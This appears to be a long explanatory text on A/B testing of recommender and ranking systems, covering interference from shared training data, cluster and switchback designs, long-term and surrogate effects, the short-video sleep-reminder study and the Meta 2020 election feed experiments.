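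In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025, revised February 2026), Li, Wang and Wang worked out when the reversal happens. They measure an algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best item. A greedy algorithm running alone has an expected regret that grows in proportion to the number of users, T. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive. The exploring algorithm's regret still grows, at best in proportion to log T. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm even though, for large T, it would do far worse running alone after a launch.

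If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, pooling the data doesn't hide the problem, since its own users still get worse results from every unnecessary trial. Li and colleagues prove that in this case, for two common families of algorithms, the test identifies the better one on average, although the size of the difference may be wrong.

Engineers often don't know which case they are in, but they can track the average outcome across everyone in the test as they give the new algorithm to more users. If the new algorithm really is better, as it appears to be, that average should rise. A fall is a warning that the new algorithm may have been relying on exploration by the other one, which now has fewer users.

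This check can come too late. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the overall result deteriorated sharply only when the greedy algorithm served about 96% of users. A company that stopped at an even split would have seen nothing wrong. On a large platform, even 1% of users may supply enough exploration to delay the decline further. Because the check compares different periods, a seasonal fall in engagement could also set off a false alarm.

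The theory assumes that all users have the same tastes. With more personalisation, other people's data matters less to each user's recommendations, and the problem should shrink. At the extreme, a model trained separately for each user would have no shared data to learn from.

### Assigning whole clusters

One remedy is to put people who affect one another in the same group. Software divides the network into clusters with many links inside and few between them, and the platform randomly assigns each cluster to a group. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, only links between clusters cause bias. If 40% of the weight in the news example crossed clusters, the bias would shrink from −5 points to −2, and the test result would be 8 points instead of 5.

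Clustering makes the estimate less precise because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike. Let each of the m users in a cluster have an outcome with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the cluster's total is mσ² from the individual users plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by the mσ² that independent users would give shows how much the variance grows:

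1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 people per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, the required sample grows by a factor of about 11. Detecting a 1% rise in viewing on the video service took 284,000 users per group with individual assignment, and would take about 3.1 million with cluster assignment. Brennan and colleagues use a more pessimistic rule that in effect counts each cluster as a single observation, which corresponds to a correlation of 1 and a factor of 1,000.

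Whether clustering is worthwhile depends on the size of the original bias. Suppose individual assignment in the news example gives a standard error of 0.3 points. Clustering would raise it to about 1. The typical error, which is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, would still fall from 5 points to 2.2. But if the original bias were only 0.3 points, clustering would raise the typical error from 0.4 to 1.

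Karrer and colleagues found that letting clusters vary in size helps. On a network of about 2 billion nodes and 90 billion links, a method that produced very unequal clusters kept many more links within clusters than one that produced equal clusters, with similar precision. Facebook also adjusts for how users behaved before the test, which recovers some of the lost precision. By default it runs individual and clustered assignment side by side, as in the Stories test. If the two give clearly different results, interference is the likely reason.

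LinkedIn builds its clusters around creators. It assigns creators to two sides at random, gives each viewer the version for the side whose posts she sees more of, and then compares the creators on the two sides. But some viewers follow creators on both sides, and at first about 30% of creators' exposure came from viewers with the other side's version. Discarding every creator for whom this share exceeded 20% removed 85% of creators but lowered the overall share only to 28.7%.

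Su and Yan's method instead removes the worst creators a few at a time and reassigns their viewers to the creators who remain. After five rounds, the figure was 17.5%, and 83% of the creators were still in the test. That is well short of the threefold reduction Su and Yan claim, though they report a figure of about 11% for a live two-week test. In that test, a ranking designed to encourage feedback significantly increased creators' activity and the share who kept posting. Su and Yan calculate that their earlier method would have lacked the statistical power to detect these increases.

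Analysts can correct for some of the remaining interference. If creators in each group get 17.5% of their exposure from viewers in the other group, treated viewers account for 82.5% of exposure for treatment creators and 17.5% for control creators, a gap of 65 percentage points. Dividing the measured difference by 0.65 then recovers the full effect, assuming each additional treated viewer has the same effect on a creator. LinkedIn also leaves out the creators with the largest audiences, typically the top 0.1%, because no clustering could contain those audiences. Analysts can reweight the remaining creators to resemble the whole population, but they still learn little about how the excluded creators would respond.

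### Keeping the training data apart

A more direct remedy for shared-data interference is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. One group's clicks then can't affect the other group's algorithm through the training log. But in an even split, both algorithms learn from half as much data as they would have after a launch. Suppose this lowers recent reading in the news example by 3 points under the new algorithm and 1 point under the old one. Recent reading would then be 27% in the new algorithm's group and 19% in the old one's, and the test would show a difference of 8 points, which is closer to the truth but still wrong. The losses cancel out only if they are equal for both algorithms.

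The problem is worse in a small test, where the new algorithm might have 1% of the data and the old one 99%. Engineers can make the comparison fairer by retraining the old algorithm from scratch on data from a control group of the same size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. But both algorithms then have far less data than they would in normal use.

Companies have other reasons to pool data. Jeunen notes that a single shared log is simpler to run, and that a business may care more about improving its product than about measuring each improvement exactly. Li and colleagues add that separating data can mean training and storing separate neural networks for every test, which is impractical when a company runs many at once. Separating the training logs also doesn't always isolate the two groups, because the models may still use shared inputs, such as an item's total number of likes,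 that combine behaviour from both.

In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise at Dable, a South Korean advertising company. Their system bids for advertising space, and a record enters the log only if the bid wins. The new model trains on all of its own records, but it uses a record from the old model only if the two models roughly agree about it. Engineers can require that the new model would have ranked the same ad highly, bid nearly as much, or both.

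In a simulation, Oh and colleagues measured how far the new model's choices differed from those of a model trained without interference, with zero meaning identical choices. The score was 6.61 with pooled data and 0.80 with separate data. When a strict filter on the choice of ad kept only 22% of the old model's records, the score was 0.51, so sharing a small amount of well-chosen data was better than sharing none.

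Oh and colleagues then ran a live comparison for one advertiser over three days. With the reference model, which was trained without interference, the cost per click was 19.58 in local currency. It was 9.73 with the pooled version, 10.74 with the separate version and 20.02 with a version that filtered on bids. The bid filter came very close to the reference, but the 95% intervals are wide and overlap. The reference model's interval runs from 13.33 to 32.16. In the simulation, the same filter had done no better than pooling. The best filter may depend on the setting, as Oh and colleagues conclude, but three days of data from one advertiser can't rule out luck.

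### Dividing the items as well as the users

A platform can also randomly assign both users and items to treatment or control, and show users only the items in their own group. Each item's clicks then come from one group, so what the system learns about an item during the test can't affect what the other group is shown. Boosted items compete only with other boosted items, as they would after a launch.

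The drawback is that everyone sees only part of the catalogue. If an algorithm is good at finding obscure items, halving the number available may reduce its performance more than its rival's, which creates a new bias. Brennan and colleagues therefore include a term for catalogue size in their full model. Habibi and colleagues object that users lose access to items they might want, and that the platform can lose sales and customers as a result.

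Brennan and colleagues simulated a community of 100 users who gained access to 10 new items in each of 100 periods. They compared four recommenders, ranging from one that chose at random to one that knew each user's tastes perfectly. With individual assignment and pooled data, the worst errors exaggerated how often users took up recommendations nearly tenfold. Clustering, separating the data, and assigning users and items jointly all reduced the error in the estimated effects. In the main comparison, joint assignment reduced it most and clustering least, but the order depended on how neatly users' tastes fell into groups. One advantage of clustering was that it didn't create a new error in the opposite direction by giving the algorithms less data.

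Habibi and colleagues propose a gentler design for marketplaces, which changes the order of the items without hiding any of them. To test a price rise, a travel site would divide its hotels at random into three sets. Hotels in the treated set raise their prices. The untreated set is the same size and keeps its prices, and so does a placebo set containing all the other hotels. The site then assigns each search to one of two orders:

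| Group of searches | Top of the list | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untreated hotels | Placebo hotels | Treated hotels |
| B | Treated hotels | Placebo hotels | Untreated hotels |

Each block lists the most relevant hotels first. People pay most attention to the top of a list, so searches in group B approximate a site where every price has risen, and searches in group A approximate one where none has. The analyst compares bookings from the top block in the two groups and converts the percentage difference into an effect on all bookings. The treated and untreated sets need to be equal in size because the best few hotels from a large set tend to be better than the best few from a small one.

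In the Expedia simulation, this design gave an average estimate of −4.7 percentage points, close to the true value of −5, while the ordinary test gave −9.1. The design was only slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points compared with 1.4 for the ordinary test.

Every hotel remains available at a single price, but the lists are less relevant than usual because a hotel's position depends more on its set than on how well it suits the search. The method needs a preliminary period in which the lists are rearranged but prices don't change, to measure how many people book in normal conditions. It assumes that customers pay little attention to the lower blocks, that each search has enough suitable hotels to fill the top block, and that customers don't compete for the last rooms. The simulation supports the method under these conditions, but it doesn't show how well real travellers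 would fit them.

### Switching everyone at once

In a switchback test, a platform switches everyone between two versions from one period to the next, in random order. Friends, sellers and drivers therefore have the same version at the same time, so the platform doesn't need to know who affects whom.

Precision now depends on the number of periods. Suppose a service switches versions daily for four weeks, with 14 days on each, and average viewing varies by 3% from day to day for other reasons. If the days are independent, the smallest effect the test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 × 3% × √(2/14), or about 3.2%, whether the service has a million users or a billion. Shorter periods would give more comparisons, but the previous period would affect a larger share of each one.

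Such carryover is the main weakness of switchbacks. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who sees a recommendation under one algorithm and buys the product after the switch to the other. Su and Yan reject switchbacks for measuring effects on creators because creators take days to change how they post. Switching also does not remove shared-data interference if both algorithms train on the whole log, since Tuesday's model can learn from what Monday's model showed.

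*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* nevertheless rates switchbacks best in simulations where carryover is the main threat. The apparent conflict arises partly because the alternative is a test that mixes versions every day. If yesterday's version affects everyone today, such a test never shows what a consistent history of one version would do. A switchback with long periods comes closer because most days follow a day on the same version, though it still fails if the effects last longer than the periods.

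### Matching the design to the interference

The same work compares six designs by their worst result across a range of plausible kinds of interference, taking precision and cost into account. It recommends individual assignment for a set of advertising data, switchbacks for data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN and clusters for data from the video app Kuaishou. The researchers simulated the interference and chose the weights for each kind of cost, so the results don't measure how much interference the real services have. They show that the best design depends on the assumptions, so a team has to examine those before the test starts.

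A platform may face several kinds of interference at once, and a team can combine designs to address them. For example, it could assign clusters of friends to each algorithm and also train each algorithm on its own group's data. The table lists the designs that best fit each source of interference.

| Source of interference | Likely error in an ordinary test | Suitable design | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
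| Friends pass content on or share a feature | Misses part of the effect | Clusters of people who interact | Many more users needed |
| Creators respond to viewers' feedback | Shows little or no effect on creators | Clusters of viewers built around creators | Leaves out creators with the largest audiences |
| Items or sellers compete for places in a list | Counts sales or views that merely moved | Prioritised ranking, or joint assignment of users and items | Less relevant lists, or a smaller catalogue |
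| Users draw on a shared supply that recovers quickly, such as delivery drivers | Overstates or understates the effect | Switchback | Few periods to compare, and carryover between them |
| Algorithms train on pooled data | Shrinks the difference or reverses it | Separate training data, joint assignment, or clusters of users with similar tastes | Less data for each algorithm, a smaller catalogue, or lower precision |

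## Effects over time and the algorithm's own learning

Most platform tests last a few weeks, but a launched change can stay in place for years. Even a test free of interference can mislead, because the effect it measures may grow, fade or reverse after the test ends.

### How effects change

Some effects fade because people try whatever is new, which researchers call a novelty effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a Pinterest test of notification badges that ran for more than a year, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. In a primacy effect, people attached to the old version need time to adjust to a better one, so a good change looks bad at first.

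Experience also changes how people use a service, which is known as user learning. When Bing deliberately gave some people worse search results, they searched more at first to finish the same tasks. Gradually they lost confidence and came back less often.

Return visits are especially slow to respond. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues organised said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size L along an exponential curve, then

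effect after t days = L × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

After 14 days, a change that will eventually raise daily users by 1% has raised them by only 0.28%. By the sample-size rule, detecting 0.28% takes about 13 times as many users as detecting 1%, so a short test could easily miss it.

An average over active users can also hide a loss of users. Suppose 1,000 people each click on 10 items a day, and a new ranking drives away 100 of them without changing how much the others click. Clicks per active user stay at 10, while total clicks fall from 10,000 to 9,000. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) therefore argues for measuring how many people stay as well as what they do.

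Creators adapt too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a large short-video platform that reserved some places in the feed for new and little-known videos. They assigned both viewers and videos to groups and counted the videos that earned more than 100 positive responses within a week of losing this extra exposure. The group with reserved places had 119% more such videos. The gap kept growing because creators in that group made more videos that found an audience. Ordinary tests assign only viewers, so they miss this benefit and often show either no gain or a loss in engagement.

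Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some viewers for four weeks to test whether viewers benefit from a larger choice. This reduced the number of satisfied daily users, as predicted from surveys, and the loss grew over time. The result supports exploration only indirectly, because hiding videos at random removes popular ones as well as obscure ones. Losing favourites may hurt viewers more than gaining unknown videos helps them.

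### The sleep-reminder experiment

The recommender also changes during a test, because it retrains on how people respond. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a case in which this may have caused a campaign to have the opposite of its intended effect. To reduce late-night use, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

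The campaign ran as an experiment from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of registered users to treatment and the rest to control. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to the scores of reminder videos for treated users. The bonus stopped once a reminder appeared in a user's feed. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign altered at most 0.25% of a treated user's recommendations on any day.

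Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group who had been active on the first day. At least one reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall.

These averages include the many treated users who never received a reminder. Dividing them by the 16.2-point difference in exposure gives the effect on people who received one because of the campaign. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 93% and their overall use by 13.5%. The 93% is probably too high, because it compares their increase with the average late-night use of all users. About a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the campaign. The people the boost reached were awake and using it, so their usual late-night use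 must have been above average, and the same increase would be a smaller percentage of it.

The groups still differed after the boost had ended. A week-by-week analysis, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself, found these increases:

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 week later | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | 5.0% | 0.9% |
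| 6 weeks later | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% | No detectable difference |

The later increases in total use are close to the smallest the study could detect, and some are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The increase in late-night use is clear throughout.

### What the system may have learned

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. They suggest that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Since it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the estimate. When the boost put a celebrity in these users' feeds, the users responded, and the system adjusted its later recommendations.

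In their model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best and m is the system's estimate of that share. New evidence moves the estimate to

m + ω(θ − m)

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight the system gives to the new evidence. Revising the feed is costly, so the system does so only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold Δ, that is, if ω|θ − m| > Δ.

Suppose the ideal share is 10%, the system's estimate is 2%, and the threshold is 3 percentage points. Ordinary viewing produces weak evidence, with ω at 0.2, so the estimate moves by only 1.6 points, which is below the threshold, and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 4 points, and the celebrity share of the feed rises to 6% and stays there after the boost ends.

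The researchers could not inspect the platform's models, so they looked for patterns that this account predicts. They first looked at people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. As predicted, these people's total use was the same in the treatment and control groups. But the campaign might have influenced who stayed off the app at night, so Luo and colleagues repeated the check with people who had not used it at night in the week before the campaign. Total use was again the same in both groups. Late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group. This difference could be due to chance, but the reminders may have worked as intended on people who weren't already staying up.

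Recommendations also shifted across many of the 38 video categories, and most of the shifts lasted. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, while the shares for cars, books and news fell. The categories that gained most tended to be ones celebrity fans had already been seeing before the campaign. Novelty may explain part of the initial effect, since the effect on late-night use was only half as large in the week after the boost ended. But novelty alone would have increased interest in the reminders themselves, and that interest would have faded once they disappeared, so it doesn't explain a difference eight weeks later.

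The reminders might also have worked as advertisements that made people want more celebrity content. If so, people should have watched a larger share of the videos recommended to them, especially in celebrity-related categories. That share did rise in almost every category, but the increase had no clear relation to celebrity content. People also did not watch more live streams, which the boosted feed did not control, and this counts against the idea that the campaign simply made them like the app more.

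There is little support for a further prediction, that the system would have the most to learn about people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated increase in celebrity recommendations was largest for these people, at 1.1% to 1.7%, and roughly zero for those who had been seeing the most. But none of the differences between these groups was statistically significant.

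The evidence that the feed changed is stronger than the evidence about why it changed. Celebrity videos increased by a smaller percentage than games or anime, which is odd if the system had learned that users like celebrities. Another possible explanation is that the reminders kept some people on the app later at night, and this became a habit. If people watch more games and anime at night, the extra use would change the mix of recommendations even if the system learned nothing new about their interest in celebrities. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns and not reshape the feed, but this argument is weaker if people watch different things late at night.

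Both groups' recommendations came from models trained on pooled data, so the control group's feeds may have changed too. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the measured effect too small, because control users would receive some of the same improvements. They expect the spillover to be limited, since only a tenth of users were treated. The effect would be understated only if what the system learned from treated users also suited control users. If it made control users' feeds worse, the comparison would overstate the effect.

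### Keeping some users on the old version

The simplest way to measure a lasting effect is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without a change after everyone else has it. Cunningham and colleagues describe holdouts that run for 6 to 12 months and measure the combined effect of all of a team's launches. If ten changes each gained 0.5% in their own tests, the team might expect a total gain of about 5%, but a holdout might show only 3%. This happens because statistically significant estimates tend to be too high, novelty effects fade, and some changes duplicate one another.

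Holdouts can also show that an effect reverses over time. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its measures of content quality, including those that demote clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most metrics, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

Some holdouts last for years. Twitter began keeping a group on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 analysis found that its members saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Facebook's testing system has a group that receives none of the changes under test, and Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used that group as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

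Engineers have to maintain the old version throughout a long holdout, and its users miss any improvements. The results can also be hard to interpret. If the product keeps changing, the comparison measures the effect of a sequence of changes and can't show what the latest version would have done on its own.

The music service Pandora avoided this problem by keeping its treatments fixed. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report a 21-month experiment on almost 35 million listeners, which began in June 2014. Pandora put 1% of listeners in each of nine groups, one for each combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per break. Another 10% formed a control group with the usual schedule. New listeners entered the groups in the same proportions as existing ones.

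More advertising reduced the hours and days people listened and made them less likely to listen at all in the final month. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a month-long test would have suggested. A company relying on the shorter test would have greatly underestimated how many listeners it would lose by running more adverts.

More advertising also led more people to pay for the version without adverts, whereas observational methods had suggested that subscriptions would fall. In a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that subscriptions settled in less than six months but listening took more than a year. How long a test should run therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the change being tested. These experiments varied the adverts, not the choice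 of music, so a new ranking might take more or less time to have its full effect.

### Returning both groups to the same treatment

A long test shows how an effect changes, but it may not show why. Suppose displaying more adverts on a search engine raises clicks on them by 10% in the first week but by only 3% three months later. Users may have learned to ignore adverts, or the season may have changed what they were searching for.

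*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google tells these apart. After the test, Google shows both groups the same number of adverts for a while, in what the paper calls a post-period. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced earlier. If the group that used to see more adverts now clicks 6% less than the other group, learning accounts for the decline, since 1.10 × 0.94 is about 1.03.

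A post-period gives a result only after months of treatment. To get one sooner, Google runs a second experiment alongside the first. Each day it shows the extra adverts to a freshly chosen set of users who normally see the usual number. Both groups see the extra adverts that day, so a difference in how often they click reflects what the long-term group has learned. Google found strong learning effects on smartphones and cut the number of adverts there by about half over two years.

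Microsoft has used a method that estimates user learning from ordinary tests, without a post-period or extra groups. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) acknowledges that the method can mistake other changes over time for learning, such as a feature working better at weekends or in December.

In a recommender, a post-period measures what the model has learned as well as what users have learned. The eight weeks after the sleep campaign were in effect a post-period, since both groups again had the same ranking rule. The remaining difference between the groups could have come from users' habits, the system's updated estimates of their tastes, or both. To separate these, a platform could restore the earlier profiles of a random half of the treated users when the boost ended. If late-night use returned to normal in that half but stayed high in the other, the system's learning would be responsible.

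### Predicting later effects from early ones

Platforms can't run every test for a year, so they try to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, known as surrogates. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as visits in the first week when the outcome is visits over six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to find a better surrogate.

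A surrogate index combines several early measurements. Analysts first use past data to estimate h(S), the average long-term outcome among people with early measurements S. They then apply it to everyone in a new test:

predicted long-term effect = average h(S) in treatment group − average h(S) in control group

Suppose that, in past data, people who visited on one more day in their first week visited on five more days over the next six months. If a new ranking adds 0.1 days in the first week, the index predicts 0.5 more days over the following six months.

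This prediction relies on the surrogacy assumption, that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. Formally, the long-term outcome Y must be independent of the user's group W given the early measurements S. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) adds a second condition, comparability, which requires the relationship between early and later outcomes to be the same in the past data and the new test. Confounding is a further risk. People with plenty of free time visit often in both periods, so an extra early visit may not cause any later ones.

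Clickbait shows how surrogacy can fail. Suppose it adds 0.1 visiting days in the first week, which would normally lead to 0.5 more days later. But it also disappoints people, who then visit on 0.8 fewer days, a drop that can't be predicted from their early visits. The index predicts a gain of 0.5 days, but the true effect is a loss of 0.3. Facebook's experiment with quality measures followed the same pattern.

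A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when teams optimize for it directly. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. Sending everyone a notification on day 7 would raise activity that day without necessarily making anyone more likely to stay.

A permanent change is also hard to evaluate with a short test, because it continues to affect people after the test ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that accounts for this continued exposure. The method outperformed existing ones in two experiments on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users.

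Surrogates can still support good decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that launch decisions at Netflix based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of cases. But the decisions would usually match if most tests show no improvement at either point, and two months is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

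Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from past experiments where possible, because randomisation removes the confounding. Analysts can compare the short-term and long-term effects of many earlier changes, though chance can create a false relationship between them. If the treatment group in one test happens to contain keener users, its early and later results will both look good. Analysts can remove this error by splitting each test's users at random, then taking the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other. Few platforms have enough long experiments to do this well, and the most harmful changes tend to be missing from those experiments because teams stop such tests early.

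## Experiments run jointly by platforms and academics

Platforms seldom test how their feeds affect political attitudes, and outsiders rarely learn the results when they do. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study was an attempt to run such tests and publish the findings. Meta, then called Facebook, altered the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 presidential election. Academics from outside the company helped design the experiments and had the final say over the papers.

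### Who designed, ran and paid for the study

Researchers at Meta approached two academics, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 colleagues, and Facebook (2020) announced the project that August. The academics proposed the questions and the designs. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, which Tucker co-founded.

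A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, describes how the two sides divided the rest of the work. Meta and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data. Meta wrote the code that turned raw logs into usable measures, and the academics reviewed it. Both sides analysed the data, and the academics wrote the papers with feedback from Meta. The lead academic authors controlled the text and its publication. Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, but didn't pay the academics.

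The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses before the data became available, so readers can check whether the papers left out disappointing results. Facebook promised not to block any paper, though it could review drafts to remove confidential or personal information.

Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Facebook showed invitations to the studies at the top of 14.6 million users' feeds in August and September 2020, and that 193,880 users (1.3%) agreed to take part. Participants consented to surveys, the use of their activity data and possible changes to their feeds, but they didn't know which version they would get. They could leave at any time. The team had agreed to stop the experiments before the election if it detected much larger effects on participants' welfare than expected.

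Because so few people accepted, the volunteers were unusual. Those who kept the normal Facebook feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average monthly user. To estimate effects on Facebook users in general, the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were underrepresented in the sample. Weighting can correct only for the characteristics it includes, and it makes estimates less precise.

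### Three changes to the feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for some users. The experiment covered more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a second experiment, in which researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some volunteers in the same Facebook pool.

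The third experiment tested the common idea that social media traps people in echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and moved posts from politically like-minded sources down the feeds of half of them. A Facebook model scored each person's politics from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and a page's score was the average of its audience's scores. For a conservative user, friends, pages and groups scoring 0.6 or more were like-minded, and those scoring 0.4 or less were cross-cutting, meaning from the other side.

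Each experiment lasted three months. The first and third ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The table shows how the Facebook feeds changed.

| | Usual feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from all other sources | 25.6% | 33.2% | 29.2% | 35.9% |
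| Daily time on Facebook, compared with the average monthly user | 73% more | 37% more | 64% more | No detectable change from the usual feed |

The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. Uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% to 4.4%, and political content rose by 15%. On Instagram, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 22% and uncivil content did not fall.

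Removing reshares reduced political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 31%. It also made participants less knowledgeable about recent news. Most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and Andrew Guess, one of the lead authors, points out that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The loss of knowledge was clear among participants, but the weighted estimate for all Facebook users was too imprecise to confirm it.

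In the third experiment, people whose feeds were changed to show fewer like-minded posts saw about 92 a day, compared with 143 in the control group. Less than half of the freed space went to posts from the other side. More of it went to sources that leaned neither way, probably because people follow few accounts they disagree with. Participants also became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

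### Attitudes that did not detectably change

None of the three experiments found a significant change in affective polarization. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce both affective polarization and polarization on policy issues, but neither fell significantly. Voter turnout didn't change detectably either.

Nyhan and colleagues give the most detail on how large an effect their experiment could have missed. They measured eight main attitudes in surveys after the election, while the altered feeds were still running. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was an increase of 0.056 standard deviations, which was not significant after correcting for multiple outcomes. A further test ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on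 all eight. None of the team's 272 estimates for subgroups, such as strong partisans or people with little digital experience, was significant.

The experiment could detect quite small effects on affective polarization. By the sample-size rule, a test with about 11,700 people per group can detect an effect of about 0.037 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues report 0.019, presumably because they adjusted for the answers people gave before the experiment. The experiment could therefore probably have detected an effect among its participants as large as the 0.027 that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge later found. The weighted estimates for all Facebook users are less precise and can't exclude an effect of that size.

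The researchers suggest several reasons for the null results. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the typical user's feed, and people also get political information from television and from each other. Three months may be too short, and opinions are hard to shift during a heated campaign. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought it unethical to increase it, but increasing it might affect polarization more than reducing it does.

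Interference is another possibility, because participants with a chronological feed still read posts by friends whose own feeds came from the algorithm.

### Leaving the platform, or losing only the adverts

The project also tested the effects of leaving the platform altogether. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) reports an experiment on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because both groups left for the first week, the comparison measures the effect of about five more weeks away.

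Affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook (with a 95% interval from −0.062 to almost exactly zero) and by 0.030 among those who left Instagram. Neither result was significant after a correction for the number of outcomes, so the paper reports both as null. Yet both estimates are slightly larger than the 0.027 that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported as an effect. An experiment of this size cannot reliably distinguish a change that small from no change.

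Leaving Facebook had clearer effects on knowledge. People became worse at telling real recent news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. They may have become slightly better at spotting misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, but this result was not significant after correction. In a working paper from April 2025, the team reported that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression. Iyer notes that this effect is smaller than those of psychological treatments and of earlier, smaller experiments on quitting social media. The improvement from leaving Instagram was not significant after correction.

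The most recent of these papers, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments, one with 36,906 Facebook users and the other with 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the election, Meta removed political adverts from the feeds of a random part of each sample. The team found no detectable effect on polarization, political knowledge, turnout, campaign donations or opinions of the candidates, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. Most of the presidential adverts had targeted their own party's supporters, often to ask for money, which left less scope for changing minds.

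The adverts were cheap enough that they could have been worth buying even if their effect was too small for the experiment to detect. A research brief published by the Cato Institute converts the experiment's estimates into upper limits. An extra $1,000 of spending brought at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or 30 net votes when people who switched candidates are also counted. It raised at most $2,208 in donations. Earlier research put the yield of television adverts at 6 votes per $1,000, so the Facebook and Instagram adverts could have been just as cost-effective.

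### The feed that changed during the experiment

The result of an experiment that compares a chronological feed with an algorithmic one depends on how the algorithm ranked posts at the time. Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these changes altered the control group's feed during the study, and that Guess and colleagues had not mentioned them.

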